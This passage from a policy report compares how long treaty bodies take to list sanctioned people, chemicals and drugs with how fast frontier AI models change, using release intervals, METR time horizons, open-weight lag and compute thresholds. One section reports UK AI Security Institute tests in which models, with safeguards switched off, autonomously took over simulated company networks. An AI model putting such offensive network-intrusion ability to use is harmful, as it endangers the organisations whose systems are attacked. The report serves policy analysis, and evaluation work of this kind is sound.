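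The list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State uses a "no-objection" procedure. A state proposes a name and gives its reasons, and the chair of the sanctions committee sends the proposal to the committee's fifteen members, the same states that sit on the Security Council. They have ten working days to object, though the chair can shorten that period in urgent cases. If no one objects, the committee adds the name without waiting for a meeting or an independent expert review. The listing takes effect immediately, and all states must freeze the person's assets without delay and stop the person from entering or crossing their territory.

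The procedure is slow when a member objects or places a "hold" to gain time. India first asked the committee in 2009 to list Masood Azhar, the leader of the Pakistani militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, and China held up repeated requests. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made another request on 27 February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir. China placed a hold on it in March but later lifted it. The committee listed Azhar on 1 May, 63 days after the last request and about ten years after the first.

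The procedure has been too fast for the people on the list. The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on 17 October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets two days later. No one had told him the evidence against him, and he could not appeal to a court or independent body at the UN. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him because it violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure.

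The EU gave Kadi a summary of reasons and listed him again. In July 2013 the court ruled against that listing too, because none of the allegations had enough evidence behind it. The UN had already removed him from its own list in October 2012, after eleven years.

Youssef Nada's listing confined him for several years to Campione d'Italia, the Italian enclave of less than two square kilometers where he lived. Switzerland surrounds the enclave and applied the UN travel ban, so he could not leave. Swiss investigators closed their case in 2005 without finding support for the accusations, but he stayed on the list until 2009. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. In a 2016 ruling on Iraq sanctions, the court held that national courts must be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary.

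In its 2008 Kadi ruling, the European Court of Justice accepted that authorities may freeze assets quickly and without warning, since a suspect who knew in advance could move the money. The court found a violation because Kadi afterwards received neither reasons for the freeze nor a fair chance to challenge them.

The Security Council responded in 2009 by creating an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list. Until 2011 a single committee member could keep a person on the list, because removal required consensus. Since then, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to reject it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. The Ombudsperson has four months to gather information and two to discuss the case with the person, and can extend each stage by up to two months. Removal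 therefore usually takes many times longer than the two weeks needed for an uncontested listing.

These rulings concern penalties against named people. A ban on a chemical also harms particular companies, but it applies to everyone who makes or uses the chemical, so the same legal complaints would probably be weaker.

### How voting rules affect the lag

Whether one state can block a decision explains the extreme cases better than the size of the majority required. The Rotterdam COP and the UN sanctions committee both require consensus, and both have left cases open for ten years or more. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any state object but allows the Conference to overrule it. A state that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain, which may be why the Novichok dispute ended in consensus.

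A consensus rule is also easier to satisfy in a small group. If each member had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that no one objects would be

15 members: 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74%

167 members: 0.98¹⁶⁷ ≈ 3%

Real governments don't decide independently, since allies often object together and many countries have no stake in a given item. The true gap is probably smaller, but the calculation shows why treating silence as approval can work in a committee of fifteen and often fails in a full COP.

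Treaties differ in how they protect a state that opposes a listing. The Stockholm Convention allows a three-quarters vote but lets most parties opt out, and CITES requires a two-thirds vote but allows reservations. A Rotterdam listing binds all parties but requires consensus, so any party can block it. Governments have sometimes accepted majority decisions without an opt-out. The 1961 drug convention requires only a simple majority, and a Montreal adjustment requires two-thirds. In both treaties, states had already agreed to control the general type of substance when they joined.

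The table gives the listing lag for each case. For chrysotile, which has not been listed, the table counts from October 2006, when a COP first considered it.

| Case | Lag | Voting rule | Main cause of speed or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions, uncontested name | About 2 weeks | No objection from 15 members | No outside review or waiting period |
| UN sanctions, Masood Azhar | About 10 years | No objection from 15 members | Repeated holds by one member |
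| Montreal adjustment | At least 13 to 14 months | Consensus, or two-thirds as a last resort; binds all parties | Substance already covered, no ratification |
| Novichok agents | 20 months | No objection, or two-thirds at the Conference; binds all parties | Fixed deadlines; one objection led to about 8 months' delay |
| Kigali Amendment | About 116 months | Consensus, or two-thirds as a last resort; binds only states that ratify | More than 7 years of dispute over scope, cost and deadlines |
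| Chrysotile asbestos | About 20 years so far, still unlisted | Consensus of all parties; would bind all | A few parties block the listing |

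## How fast do frontier AI systems change?

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new best model about every two months. The most capable model in the world typically held that position for about seven weeks. In November 2026, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and models that anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed ones.

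The interval between releases indicates how often governments would have a new model to nominate. Changes in the lead show how soon a list that named the most capable model would be out of date. Growth in capability affects expert review because reviewers have to describe what models can do. The spread of downloadable models limits how long a control on their developers would work.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
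|---|---|---|
| Release | A new best model every 56 to 93 days, depending on the company (median) | January 2025 to August 2026 |
| Leadership | About 7 weeks in the lead (median) | February 2024 to July 2026 |
| Capability | Time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months | Estimate of November 2026 |
| Spread | Open-weight models about 4 months behind (average) | From January 2026 |

### Releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

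Chemicals can be identified by their structure, but companies choose their models' version numbers, so any count of new models needs a rule. A simple rule is to count a release only if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same company on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI builds this index by combining the results of many tests into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

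Applying this rule to Epoch AI's scores and release dates, which run to 13 August 2026, gives 23 releases:

| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 21 Jan 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | o3-pro, 10 Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (update), 5 Jun 2025 |
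| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 7 Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 Aug 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 Mar 2026 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 Apr 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | | |
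| **Median interval: 63 days** | **56 days** | **93 days** |

Across the three companies, that is one release every 26 days on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash both missed their company's record by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. Counting them would change the medians only slightly, to 57 days for OpenAI and 88 for Google.

Google's figure rests on only five intervals, and the company has since sped up its releases. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (November 2026).

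Trackers with different counting rules list many more models. Epoch AI's table contains 28 OpenAI models for the same period because it includes small, cheap versions and variants launched together. These models came out on 16 separate dates, with a median of 37 days between one date and the next. Epoch AI also publishes a longer table that lists some models several times, once for each setting it tested.

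Dates can also differ between trackers. That longer table lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. If a treaty deadline ran from "release", the drafters would have to specify which date counts.

### How long a model stays in the lead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times by July 2026, counting that first change, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for a little over three months.

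Rivals needed a year to catch GPT-4 partly because it was so far ahead. The steps since then have been smaller and more frequent. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty in its score spans more than three points. Some of the 17 changes may therefore not reflect a real difference in ability.

The leading company changes less often than the leading model. In eight of the 17 cases where a new model took the lead, by Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI replaced its own model. It held the lead from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and again from December 2025 to June 2026 with another four. A list that named developers would have gone out of date more slowly than one that named models.

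### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of growing AI capability is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually needs much less time, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task and then fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. In simplified form, the curve is

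chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵇ must equal one quarter. With b = 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would therefore reach 80% only on tasks of two hours or less.

The curve does not show that results vary a lot between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

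In METR's original data the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, as METR (2026) recalled when it enlarged its set of tasks that January. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The difference is large over a year:

7-month doubling: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times longer

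3.6-month doubling: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times longer

In the November update, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours on the old set unreliable.

Measuring AI systems also takes time, with one evaluation taking METR at least one to two weeks. As of its May 2026 update, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April. An expert committee reviewing models for a treaty list would face the same problem and would probably need a wider range of tests.

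### Is progress speeding up?

The top ECI score has also risen faster since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. It has risen by about 14 points a year since then, and 14 points is 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Among models without this training, the top score rose by six points a year.

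The speedup may be concentrated in programming and mathematics. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found it on three measures that rely heavily on these fields. Computers can check answers in both, so developers can train models on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. A fourth measure showed no clear acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

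METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research on AI.

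Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone support a weaker claim, that progress jumped once in early 2026 and was otherwise steady. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If that is right, capabilities exist earlier than release dates indicate.

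### How reliable is the time horizon?

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although few people attempted some tasks and nobody completed others. In January 2026 it had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put METR's 3.6 months between about 3.2 and 4.0. But the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

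Both results can hold because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The same error can be expressed as time:

log₂(2.3) × 3.6 months ≈ 4.3 months

If METR's horizons are 2.3 times too long, models will reach any given horizon about four months later than the chart implies.

METR's estimate of the doubling time would be wrong if its error in measuring task length grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's more skilled testers had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, because skilled people finish sooner, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

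Choosing a different reasonable curve lowers the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%, according to METR (2026). This also has little effect on the long-run doubling time if it shifts the horizons of successive models about equally.

A bigger limitation is that METR mostly tests well-defined technical tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons in other kinds of work. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they grew at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

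METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave six models real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two that then led the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

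In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) goes further and argues that the time-horizon chart is badly misleading about real work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Another of his comparisons implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

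That other comparison is between the internal figures and an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, and gives gaps of 133-fold for OpenAI and 177-fold for Google. METR's highest figure that November was 27 hours, for the easier standard of 50% success. Part of these larger gaps therefore seems to come from the extrapolation rather than METR's measurements, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer.

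METR wouldn't necessarily dispute a gap of that size. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. The important disagreement is about growth. If real-world horizons also double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is equivalent to a delay of

log₂(33) × 3.6 months ≈ 18 months

If they grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. That is evidence against a single doubling time for all work, but four months of data from one company are too little to establish a different one.

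How much this matters for a treaty depends on the hazard. Naam's criticism is strongest for forecasts about automating whole jobs or research programs, because that work requires judgment and knowledge of a particular workplace. Breaking into a computer network is closer to the tasks METR measures, because the attempt either works or fails.

### How capabilities spread

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI.

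Other ways of measuring the delay give a longer estimate. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with a score of 152, on 16 June 2026, seven months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to reach that level. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range. This assumes that the tests behind the ECI reflect the ability that worries regulators, and an open-weight model could be further behind or closer on a particular hazard.

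A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw it by switching off access. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the original download page, but not the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies work without a connection to the developer, and their owners can share them or retrain them to remove safeguards. A license may forbid some uses, but the developer has to find the user to enforce it. Stocks of a banned chemical eventually run out if production stops, but a model file doesn't wear out and can be copied at almost no cost.

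Computing power still limits who can use the largest models, but the price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed test score drops about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

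Training has become more efficient too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, and 4.9 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. The newer model scores about 15 points higher on the ECI with less than a quarter of the computation. These are two models from one company, and OpenAI may have used larger models to help train the second, so the comparison doesn't give a general rate of improvement. But it shows how a rule that covers only models above a fixed amount of training computation can fail to cover newer models as capable as those it was written for.

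### The UK's test networks, April to December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. Its results show when this specific hazard developed.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, never succeeded against the institute's much harder network, which had strengthened security and no deliberately planted way in.

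On 1 December 2026 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two newer OpenAI models had compromised the hard network in every completed run. Both worked without human help and did original security research in the process. The report came seven to eight months after the first success on the easy network, about as long as CITES takes to turn an uncontested proposal into a ban.

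The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result shows a large change within five months of GPT-5.6 Sol's release, but it doesn't show that either model could defeat an alert security team. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities.

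GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so the expense would deter few attackers with access to such a model without its safeguards. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in this field too, one with similar abilities could be available to download by mid-2027.

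## How much does AI change during one treaty listing?

At the recent pace, about six AI models would successively be the world's most capable in the time the UN needed to list a nitazene, and about 41 in the time it took to list PFOA. A listing that names a single model would be out of date before any of these treaties made it binding, but one that names a dangerous ability could stay useful for years. Even then, the control has to take effect before people can download a model with that ability, and the shortest of the five lags below is at least two months too long.

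### Five listing lags measured against AI progress

A leading model typically stays ahead for seven weeks, and METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The table shows how many seven-week leads and how many doublings fit into each of five listing lags. The last column shows how many times longer the time horizon would grow, calculated as 2 raised to the number of doublings.

| Case | Listing lag | Seven-week leads | 3.6-month doublings | Growth in time horizon |
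|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 66 months | 41 | 18.3 | 330,000-fold |
| PFHxS | 77 months | 48 | 21.4 | 2.7-million-fold |
| Novichok agents | 600 days | 12 | 5.5 | 44-fold |
| Nitazenes (1961 convention) | 284 days | 6 | 2.6 | 6-fold |
| MDMB-FUBINACA (1971 convention) | 464 days | 9 | 4.2 | 19-fold |

The PFHxS lag may be a month too short, because the OECD dates Norway's nomination to May 2017.

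The table compares scale and is not a forecast. Multiplying the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 by 330,000 gives nearly nine million hours, or about 4,500 years of full-time work for one person, and nobody knows how to test a model on a task that long. The pace could also change a lot in five years. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, there would be about nine doublings during PFOA's lag instead of 18, and little more than one during the nitazenes' lag.

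Measured time horizons give a rough check on the table. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues published the 27-hour figure 470 days after that release, and the listing of MDMB-FUBINACA took almost exactly as long. The horizon grew about twelvefold, less than the 19-fold in the table. METR had introduced new tasks in the meantime, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. Progress may also have been slower at the start of the period than at the end. Even so, in the time one fairly quick listing takes, the length of tasks that the best models could finish half the time grew from about two hours to more than three working days.

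### Which model would have led when the process began?

Suppose a listing is to become binding on 15 December 2026. Subtracting each lag from that date gives the latest date a government could have nominated it, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows which model was the most capable then.

| Lag | Nomination date | Most capable model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFHxS | July 2020 | Probably GPT-3 | None |
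| PFOA | June 2021 | Probably GPT-3 | None |
| Novichok agents | 24 April 2025 | o3 | 147 |
| MDMB-FUBINACA | 7 September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| Nitazenes | 6 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158 |

The first two rows are based on judgment because Epoch AI does not publish scores for models from before 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. ChatGPT, which introduced most of the public to this kind of AI, came out in November 2022, seventeen months after the nomination date for a listing that takes as long as PFOA's.

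If a listing had taken as long as the nitazenes' did, the leading model on the nomination date would have been one day old. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The timing looks no better for a treaty aimed at a hazard. A model first took over the UK AI Security Institute's small test network in April 2026. For a control on automated hacking to become binding in December 2026, governments would have had to nominate it before that happened. They would have needed to do so about a month earlier if the process moved as fast as the nitazenes' listing, seven months earlier at the speed of MDMB-FUBINACA's, and a year earlier at the speed of the Novichok agents'.

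An old entry can also cover too much. If governments had listed every model trained with at least as much computation as GPT-3, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, the list would now include gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model trained with 5.5 × 10²³. The entry would still apply in December 2026, but it would no longer separate frontier models from ordinary ones.

### How long does an entry stay useful?

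Let T be an entry's useful life, the time from its nomination until it no longer controls what governments meant it to control. With a listing lag of L, the entry binds no one for the first part of that life. The share of its life under control is

share = max(0, 1 − L/T)

An entry that stays useful for 40 months and takes 10 months to become binding is binding for 75% of its useful life. If becoming binding takes 40 months or longer, the share is zero. The formula assumes that a government nominates the item as soon as it appears. With a recognition lag of R, and T counted from the item's first appearance, R + L replaces L in the formula and the share falls further.

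The share counts every month equally, which is a simplification. An ability to break into computers may do the most harm early, before defenders adapt, in which case the share overstates the benefit of a late control. It understates the benefit if harm grows as more people start using the ability.

**A named model.** Governments might list the most capable model by name to limit access to its abilities, but a newer model typically overtakes it after seven weeks. The older model may be just as dangerous as before, but the listing no longer keeps its abilities from anyone who can use the newer, unlisted model. With T at seven weeks, the share is zero for all five lags. Even during GPT-4's record lead of 352 days, a listing as fast as the nitazenes' would have controlled the model for only the last 68 days, or 19% of the lead. An uncontested UN sanctions listing takes about two weeks, so a listing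 that fast would cover about 71% of a seven-week lead.

**A training-compute threshold.** Governments could instead list every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Suppose that when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, they had nominated a threshold just below its estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ training operations, to cover every model at least as capable. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133 on the ECI to GPT-4's 126. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total. The scores' margins of error overlap, but if the difference is real, the threshold would have missed a model more capable than GPT-4 within 653 days, or about 21 months.

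Governments can make a threshold last longer by setting it lower. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, and the threshold starts m times below the models it is aimed at, then

T = ln m / ln g years

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 imply that g is at least 2.8, though two models are weak evidence. If g is 3, a threshold set ten times too low lasts just over two years. To outlast PFOA's 5.5-year lag, a threshold would have to start about 420 times too low (3^5.5). For GPT-4, that threshold would be about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly a sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, so the rule would have applied to many models that nobody considered dangerous.

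A threshold lasts longer if it is meant to cover the largest new models rather than every model of a given ability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, though it labels this figure speculative. On that estimate, the threshold from March 2023 would still have covered OpenAI's best model 29 months later.

An entry could describe a dangerous ability in words, covering any model that can, for example, take over a defended company network without human help. It would apply to new models without a new nomination, much as the PFOA listing applies to newly invented compounds. It is hard to estimate how long the entry would stay useful, so the ten years in the table are an assumption.

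| Lag | Named model (T = 7 weeks) | Compute threshold (T = 653 days) | Ability in words (T = 10 years, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| PFHxS | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Novichok agents | 0% | 8% | 84% |
| Nitazenes | 0% | 57% | 92% |
| MDMB-FUBINACA | 0% | 29% | 87% |

The last column depends on whether inspectors can tell which models the words cover. Inspectors can usually tell which chemicals a listing covers. The PFHxS listing, in the UK Government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024), applies to any substance that contains a particular group of carbon, fluorine, sulfur and oxygen atoms and that can degrade to PFHxS. A chemist can check the first condition from the structural formula and can look for evidence of the second. The PFOA listing also names groups of compounds that the ban does not cover because they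 do not degrade to PFOA. When the OPCW (2020) circulated the new Novichok entries, it included registry numbers, which identify individual chemicals.

An AI model's parameters don't reveal its abilities in the same way, so someone has to test the model, and tests go out of date. Within about four months of enlarging its set of tasks, METR warned that it could no longer measure the longest horizons reliably. If a treaty wrote one fixed test into the list, the entry might be useful only while the test could tell models apart. If T were four months, the share under control would again be zero for all five lags.

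### Can control arrive before the open-weight models?

Since no listing can recall a model that people have already downloaded, a second condition applies if the aim is to keep an ability out of general circulation. Let G be the time between the first closed model with the ability and the first open-weight model with it. If a government nominates the ability on the day the closed model appears, control arrives in time only if

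L < G

The estimates in the previous section put G at about four to seven months. Epoch AI's lower figure of four months comes from a lenient test, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average to six months. The shortest of the five lags is more than nine months, so none of them meets the condition.

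Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their strongest models. The gap would have to exceed nine months to be longer than even the nitazenes' lag.

The other way to meet the condition is to start early. The head start that a government needs is L − G:

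- nitazenes: 2 to 5 months before the first closed model
- MDMB-FUBINACA: 8 to 11 months
- Novichok agents: 13 to 16 months
- PFOA: 59 to 62 months
- PFHxS: 70 to 73 months

A listing can start early only if the entry describes what it covers, because nobody can name a model that doesn't exist yet. The treaty must also accept predictions as evidence. The 1971 drug convention partly allows this, since WHO can recommend controlling a drug that people are likely to abuse, even if they aren't abusing it yet. Predicting AI abilities a few months ahead seems achievable when they are improving steadily in tests. Predicting five years ahead would have meant describing the hazards of late 2026 in the middle of 2021.

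The UK's harder test network is an example without a head start. Suppose that on 1 December 2026, the day of the institute's report, a government had nominated the ability to take over this network. If the listing had moved as fast as the nitazenes', control would begin on 11 September 2027. An open-weight model with a similar ability could appear before then, between April and July 2027, if open-weight models lag about as far behind in hacking as they do in general ability.

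A control that misses this date can still stop developers from publishing stronger models afterwards and restrict companies that rent out the computers needed to run the largest models.

### Is the comparison fair?

Counting seven-week leads exaggerates how much AI changes, because a new leading model does not necessarily bring a new hazard. Epoch AI also expects that several leads would be moderately longer if it ignored changes within the margin of error. A more cautious measure would count only large steps, such as the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI 259 days and added about eight points on the ECI. The nitazenes' lag was long enough for one such step, the Novichok agents' for two and PFOA's for almost eight. By this measure, a fast drug listing looks adequate for many purposes, but a Stockholm listing is still several generations behind.

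Doublings have a different weakness, because one doubling may be much easier than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of two to 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes counts of doublings less meaningful if they include the years when horizons were in that range. It matters less for the period since GPT-5, whose horizon was already above two hours.

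*General capability* (Lewis 2026) raises the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A small step on a benchmark may be a large step in real ability, or the reverse, so nobody can say how large an advance a new model was. If Lewis is right, the growth column in the first table is a poor guide to how much more capable models would become during a listing, and a worse guide to how much more dangerous they would become. The useful-life formula avoids most of this problem. It uses the date on which an unlisted model matched a listed one, and finding that date requires judging which model is better, but not by how much.

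Epoch AI and Naam warn that fast progress on tasks that computers can check may not carry over to other work. Fast progress is therefore a better assumption for a list aimed at automated hacking than for one aimed at AI that can replace whole research teams.

A hazard may also stay the same while the models change. If ten successive models can all give the same help to someone making a weapon, one well-written treaty entry could cover them all. The Novichok entries were still useful when states adopted them, 27 years after the first public disclosure, because the molecules had not changed. If an entry stays useful for several decades, a lag of 600 days matters very little. This is the best argument against expecting treaties to keep pace with AI releases, but it applies only if governments list the hazard itself rather than individual models.

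Drug treaties already deal with items that change quickly. With T at two years, which is longer than the average new drug lasts in a national market, the nitazenes' lag gives a share of 61% and MDMB-FUBINACA's gives 36%. Adding the time between the first report and the nomination lowers the nitazenes' share to at most 30%. These shares are probably too low for the drugs WHO selects, because it looks for persistent ones. Governments keep using the drug lists even though many of the drugs disappear before or soon after control begins, which suggests that they find a short period of control worthwhile.

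The chemical cases differ from AI in how the harm builds up. PFOA accumulates in the environment over decades, so each year of delay adds to a large existing stock. If emissions had been steady since the first warning in 1976, the 66 months of listing that followed the 2015 nomination would have added 14% to the amount already released. Real emissions were not steady, but the example shows why a slow procedure could still prevent much of the future harm. The release of an open-weight model is a single event, and a control that arrives afterward cannot prevent it, whether the delay is a month or five years.

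That contrast has limits. PFOA cannot be recalled from the environment either, so the delay also caused permanent damage. Some harm from AI may be gradual, for instance if fraud increases as more people learn to use a model. A late control could then prevent part of the harm, as it does for a chemical or a drug.

The lag in listing PFOA was also tolerable because much of the world acted before the treaty did. Eight large manufacturers phased it out voluntarily, and Canada had a similar program. Norway banned PFOA in consumer products and textiles from 2014, with some exemptions, and Canada published a broader prohibition in 2016. According to the Stockholm Convention Secretariat's *Recommendation by the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee to list perfluorooctanoic acid* (2018), these national measures had moderate costs because the market was already replacing PFOA. The few companies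 that build the strongest closed AI models could similarly restrain themselves while a treaty body deliberated. But developers of open-weight models are only months behind them and could keep going, as Chinese producers outside the PFOA programs did.

The comparison may make treaties look faster than they would be for AI, because no legal industry stood to lose from the three fastest listings. The drugs had no approved medical use, and the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* reports a finding that Novichok agents have no peaceful uses. Frontier models have many legitimate users and the backing of large companies, so governments would probably argue over exemptions as they did for PFOA, and a listing lag of nine months would be hard to repeat.

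## How quickly have governments restricted AI systems so far?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models less than a day after another company warned officials about them. It lifted the restriction 18 days later. The European Union took about a year to add one ban to its existing AI law. No international body keeps a list of controlled AI systems, so nobody can yet measure how long an international listing takes.

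| Restriction | Trigger | Proposal | Decision | Legal effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control on model weights | No single event | No public draft | January 2025 | 13 January 2025, with compliance due on 15 May | Enforcement dropped on 13 May 2025 |
| US export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 June 2026 | 12 June, about 1 p.m. | 12 June | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | 30 June 2026 |
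| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Planned launch | Government request, June 2026 | 26 June | None | 9 July 2026 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | About New Year 2026 | 19 November 2025, for the amending law | By July 2026 | In force 27 July, applied from 2 December 2026 | None set |

### The export rule of January 2025

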